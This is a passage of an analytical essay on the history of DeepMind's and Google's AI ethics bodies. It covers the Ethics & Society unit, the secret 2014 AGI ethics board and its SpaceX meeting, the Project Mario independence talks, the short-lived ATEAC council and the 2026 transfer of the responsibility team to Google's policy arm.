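The unit may have changed products without anyone outside hearing about it, since companies rarely publish internal advice. But DeepMind had promised openness, and a single documented example of such a change would have been a strong reply to the accusations of ethics-washing it was facing.

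### When the name disappeared

DeepMind does not appear to have announced that the unit was closing. The unit's page was still online on 1 August 2019, when it was archived in a copy linked from the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory. The directory's entry, *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), now marks the project as "put to rest" but gives no end date, and it wrongly lists 2018 as the unit's start.

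Staff biographies slightly narrow down when the unit's old name fell out of use. The Social Science Research Council's undated *William Isaac* lists Isaac as a research scientist on DeepMind's "Ethics and Society Team". It probably dates from before the merger of April 2023, because it refers to the company as DeepMind. MINT Research's *Iason Gabriel* must be later, because it places Gabriel on the "Ethics Research Team" of Google DeepMind. The old name therefore seems to have fallen out of use sometime between August 2019 and the years after the merger. Other titles had appeared by then. Will Hawkins, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, leads a "Responsibility Product Management team" at Google DeepMind.

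This looks more like a gradual reorganisation than a purge, and DeepMind went on employing ethicists. Still, the unit had promised to be transparent, and DeepMind fell short of that by letting it disappear without explaining what had happened to it, its principles or the six well-known advisers announced publicly at its launch.

### Google moves a responsibility team to its policy arm

In April 2024 Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. Suleyman had given much the same reason for putting such staff near the engineers.

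In August 2026 Google announced in an internal email that it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal saw the email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. None of the reports describes the team as the successor to DeepMind Ethics & Society, and testing models for weapons risks is very different from the work that unit did.

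Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and less informed about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), which dates the reorganisation to early September, also reports a worry that the team would be worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes similar fears about access and independence.

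Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. This argument has some merit, because Google sells AI through many products and a team inside DeepMind may have little say over those outside DeepMind. It can also help if the people who test a model don't report to the people who want to release it. But a lobbying department seems poorly suited to provide that independence, because part of its job is to persuade governments that Google's products are safe. Google's reply, at least as Shopifreaks summarises it, does not address this conflict.

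The transfer also came as DeepMind itself was losing independence. Hassabis had just given up the title of DeepMind chief executive, and three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One called it a "small step", but part of a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson said Hassabis was taking on a larger role in science and long-term strategy.

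## What do Google's 2014 ethics board and 2019 advisory council show?

DeepMind's founders were already worried about losing control of their technology when they sold the company to Google. According to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI industry (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), they insisted that nobody use the technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. The second condition led to the 2014 ethics board and was a much bigger demand than a research unit would have been.

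It is unclear how much the founders gave up to get the ethics board. Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered them more money but would not accept their conditions. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Demis Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his DeepMind book, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gave a different reason for rejecting Facebook in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. He said Hassabis met Zuckerberg mainly to hurry Google along, and lost interest when Zuckerberg seemed as excited about 3D printing as about AI. Both accounts may be true, but if Mallaby is right, the rejected offer is weaker evidence of how much the founders cared about oversight.

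### A board without a published membership

The public learned of the board from a leak in January 2014, when the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set it up. Google did not say who would sit on it. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board. They pointed out that Google had bought seven robotics companies in one month, including one with American military contracts, and that a lack of information leads to gossip. In an interview quoted by 9to5Google, Hassabis played down the urgency, saying that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, "but we are on the first rungs of the ladder."

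Nature World News (2016) reported that in December 2016 Mustafa Suleyman still would not name the board's members, although he had said he wanted to. When DeepMind Ethics & Society opened ten months later, Silicon Republic wrote that the board's members and the subjects they discussed were still unknown. Suleyman told Wired UK that the board dealt with the ethics of AGI, which Quartz described as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook.

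So the board would not have looked at patient records or biased algorithms. That was reasonable as long as another body did, and the Independent Review Panel did cover the health work. But DeepMind was also helping Google run its data centres and adjust the screen brightness of Android phones, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*. No outside body is known to have reviewed those projects, which were not very controversial, though later ones might have been.

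According to a 2019 report in The Economist's magazine 1843, which the same article cites, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The contract reportedly gave the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. If this is right, the 2014 board had more power on paper than any body DeepMind set up afterwards. However, the claim that the contract had legal force comes from one unnamed person.

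1843 also could not establish who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members. A board that included them might protect DeepMind from Google, but it would be a poor check on DeepMind itself, because the founders could gain complete independence from Google and still answer to nobody outside DeepMind.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, according to three people familiar with the meeting who spoke to Metz and colleagues. Musk had invested in DeepMind and had tried to buy it before Google bought it. He and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, both attended. They had fallen out about a month earlier, at Musk's birthday party, over whether AI would destroy humanity. Mallaby, whose book calls the body an AGI safety board, writes that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended and that the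 meeting settled nothing.

This was probably the board that Google had agreed to in 2014. Metz and colleagues say that DeepMind's founders had insisted on it so that their technology would do no harm after the sale, which matches the condition they had set. The dates don't fit perfectly, because Silicon Republic reports that the board convened in early 2016. DeepMind may have convened a second version after the first meeting went badly, or the later date may be wrong.

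Neither Google nor DeepMind appears ever to have published a list of the board's members, and The Verge still called the membership unclear in May 2021. Journalists have since named several people who attended the first meeting, but this does not prove that they were members, because Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman "had been invited". The people named are all technology executives or investors, although the founders had asked for ethicists as well.

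Later in 2015, Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival to DeepMind, and Hoffman afterwards joined OpenAI's board. In a passage quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Mallaby writes that the two men listened to DeepMind's plans at the meeting and then used what they heard "to double-cross" Hassabis. Hassabis had reason to be angry, but Musk had resented Google's purchase of DeepMind since 2014 and might well have started a competitor without going to the meeting.

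### Project Mario

The founders then looked for a replacement. According to the *Book review*, Suleyman had been the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Mallaby reports that the founders planned a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent people. If the members voted by simple majority and each company's three voted together, neither company could have won a disputed vote without at least two of the independents.

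In the talks, known as Project Mario, DeepMind's leaders discussed the design of a board and also suggested a partial spin-out from Google and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They believed no single company should control such a powerful technology. Google called off the talks in late April 2021, and Hassabis told the staff on a video call.

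Google had a commercial reason to refuse to give up control of DeepMind. It had paid more than $500 million for the company and was still covering its losses, and few owners would give up control in that position. Mallaby thinks DeepMind benefited from the sale, since Google put nearly a billion dollars a year into its research in London.

Hassabis told the staff that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's report, identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, which The Verge wrote was reportedly Google's highest review board. The three independent members were gone, so there was no longer any prospect of outsiders deciding a dispute between DeepMind and Google. Singh notes that Google also planned to enlarge its AI ethics research team. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but together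 they fit the critics' view that technology companies are much more willing to fund ethics research than to give up control.

DeepMind's founders were already seeking independence from Google when the company announced the unit in October 2017. Legassick and Harding wrote in the launch announcement that technologists must take responsibility for the effects of their work. Meanwhile, the founders were trying to limit Google's power over DeepMind's work, in talks that the public didn't know about. The subject was still sensitive in 2026, when Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis disliked the chapter about his long effort to get out of Google.

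The secret talks count against the simplest form of the ethics-washing charge. A company that only wanted to look ethical would have had little reason to spend years asking for an independent board in private, where it got no public credit. The founders also had selfish reasons to want autonomy, since it would have given them more power, but the three independent seats would have limited that power.

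The talks cast doubt on the unit's independence because they show that DeepMind's own leaders thought Google had too much control. When Suleyman told Wired UK that he shared the concern about "in-housing" ethics, he was probably being more candid than his readers could tell. If the founders could not get Google to accept outside control, even with a contract and years of negotiation, a new research department had no chance.

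### ATEAC's ten days

Google announced a separate body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), on 26 March 2019, a year and a half after DeepMind opened its unit. ATEAC was to have eight members and meet four times that year, according to the Vox report *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). Its subjects were to include AI's usefulness to authoritarian states, algorithms that treat groups of people differently, and whether Google should take on military work. These were harder questions about Google's own business than any that DeepMind had publicly given its unit.

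Google named all eight members at the start. They included Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy at Carnegie Mellon University; Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher; William Burns, a former American diplomat; and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath. Most of the controversy was over Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Google employees started a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender people, gay rights and immigration, and more than 2,000 of them signed it. Some people also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

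Acquisti withdrew within days, saying the council was not the right forum for his work. On 4 April Google told Vox that it was dissolving the council, which had never met. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

James's defenders could say that a council advising a company with billions of users should include conservatives. The petitioners answered that she opposed equal treatment for some of the people AI was most likely to harm. Whoever was right, Google had evidently either not asked its staff about the appointments or not listened to them. Following Wagner's first criterion for serious ethics work, that everyone with a stake should take part early, would have helped Google for purely practical reasons.

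### How the unit compares

The table compares the two bodies with the unit. The entry on the 2014 board's power rests on the report in 1843.

| | 2014 ethics board | ATEAC | The unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Openness** | No published list of members; the press has named some people who attended | All eight members named | Leaders and fellows named; a promise to publish all research |
| **Outsiders** | Musk and Hoffman attended in 2015; full membership unknown | All eight members | Six unpaid fellows, who advised DeepMind's staff |
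| **Power** | Control of any future AGI, on paper | Advice only | Research and advice only |
| **Survival** | One documented meeting; no announced end | Dissolved within ten days, before it met | Still had a web page in August 2019; no announced end |

The 2014 board kept its members secret and avoided the kind of protest that ended ATEAC. The table doesn't show that secrecy works, though, because nobody outside the companies can tell whether the board did anything useful after its first meeting. Suleyman spoke of it in 2017 as if it were active, although the founders were already trying to replace it.

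ATEAC is a weak comparison for the unit in other ways. It consisted entirely of outsiders who had agreed to attend a few meetings, so it could not survive once people refused to serve together. The unit had paid researchers and could have carried on if a fellow had resigned. ATEAC also belonged to Google, so its collapse is not evidence that DeepMind chose its fellows badly or ignored them. There was no comparable staff revolt over the fellows.

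The 2014 board is more relevant because it involved the same founders and the same owner. It still differs from the unit, because the founders wanted the board to have power over AGI and tried for years to get an equivalent. Nobody is known to have asked for the unit to have any power, so it can't have failed in the same way.

Google dissolved ATEAC, refused the independent board that DeepMind wanted, and disbanded the Independent Review Panel. No outsider is known to have been able to stop any of these decisions, and DeepMind Ethics & Society was no better protected from them.

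### Why such bodies fail

Wagner's essay came out the year before ATEAC, but its argument applies to both Google bodies. If companies turn to ethics because it is easier than regulation, they have no reason to give an ethics body powers that would constrain them, and they can drop it when it becomes a nuisance. ATEAC fits this argument well, because it could only advise and Google dissolved it as soon as it attracted more criticism than it deflected. The 2014 board fits less well, because it was backed by a contract and because the pressure for it came from DeepMind's founders, not from critics whom Google needed to placate. Wagner does not insist that oversight be public, so the board could have met his criteria with a secret membership, but it failed them by publishing no decisions or reasons.

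After ATEAC was dissolved, Bryson wrote in a blog post that outside experts had lost an opportunity to influence Google. Her view deserves some weight even if ATEAC was partly a publicity exercise, because a company can set up a panel for bad reasons and still learn something from it. However, four meetings a year would not have given the members much influence, and Google could have ignored them. The employees who signed the petition had no formal role in the council, but they changed Google's mind in about a week.

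Mallaby blames the outsiders more than the company. He thinks the people a company invites onto such a panel have interests of their own, which wreck it. The SpaceX meeting is a good example, since Musk and Hoffman were soon backing a competitor, but it is a less convincing argument against outside oversight in general. DeepMind could have foreseen that a man who had just tried to buy the company would not be a neutral overseer, and it could have looked for people with less at stake. The Independent Review Panel's members, by contrast, had no rival company to promote, and they published two critical reports.

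At ATEAC, the problem was more the members' reputations than their commercial interests. An academic who joins a company's panel lends it some credibility, and may lose some of their own if colleagues dislike the company or the other members. That makes the most independent people quick to leave. Musk and Hoffman had almost the opposite problem, because they had a strong interest in hearing DeepMind's plans.

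Hassabis came to a broader conclusion, that safety does not come from governance structures. He had spent years trying to build one, so his opinion is a considered one. The 2014 board partly supports it, since an impressive contract did not produce a board that is known to have decided anything. Mallaby, who spent nearly four years on the book, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis "really does care about safety, genuinely, sincerely."

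But the history does not show that governance structures cannot work, because Google never agreed to the board with three independent members, so it was never tested. Hassabis's conclusion also suits Google, which had refused to be bound by such a structure. And if structures don't make AI safe, safety depends heavily on who runs the laboratory, and Hassabis no longer has the title of chief executive.

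Mallaby shares some of this scepticism about company panels but draws a different lesson. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), he called for governments to regulate AI urgently, a position close to Wagner's.
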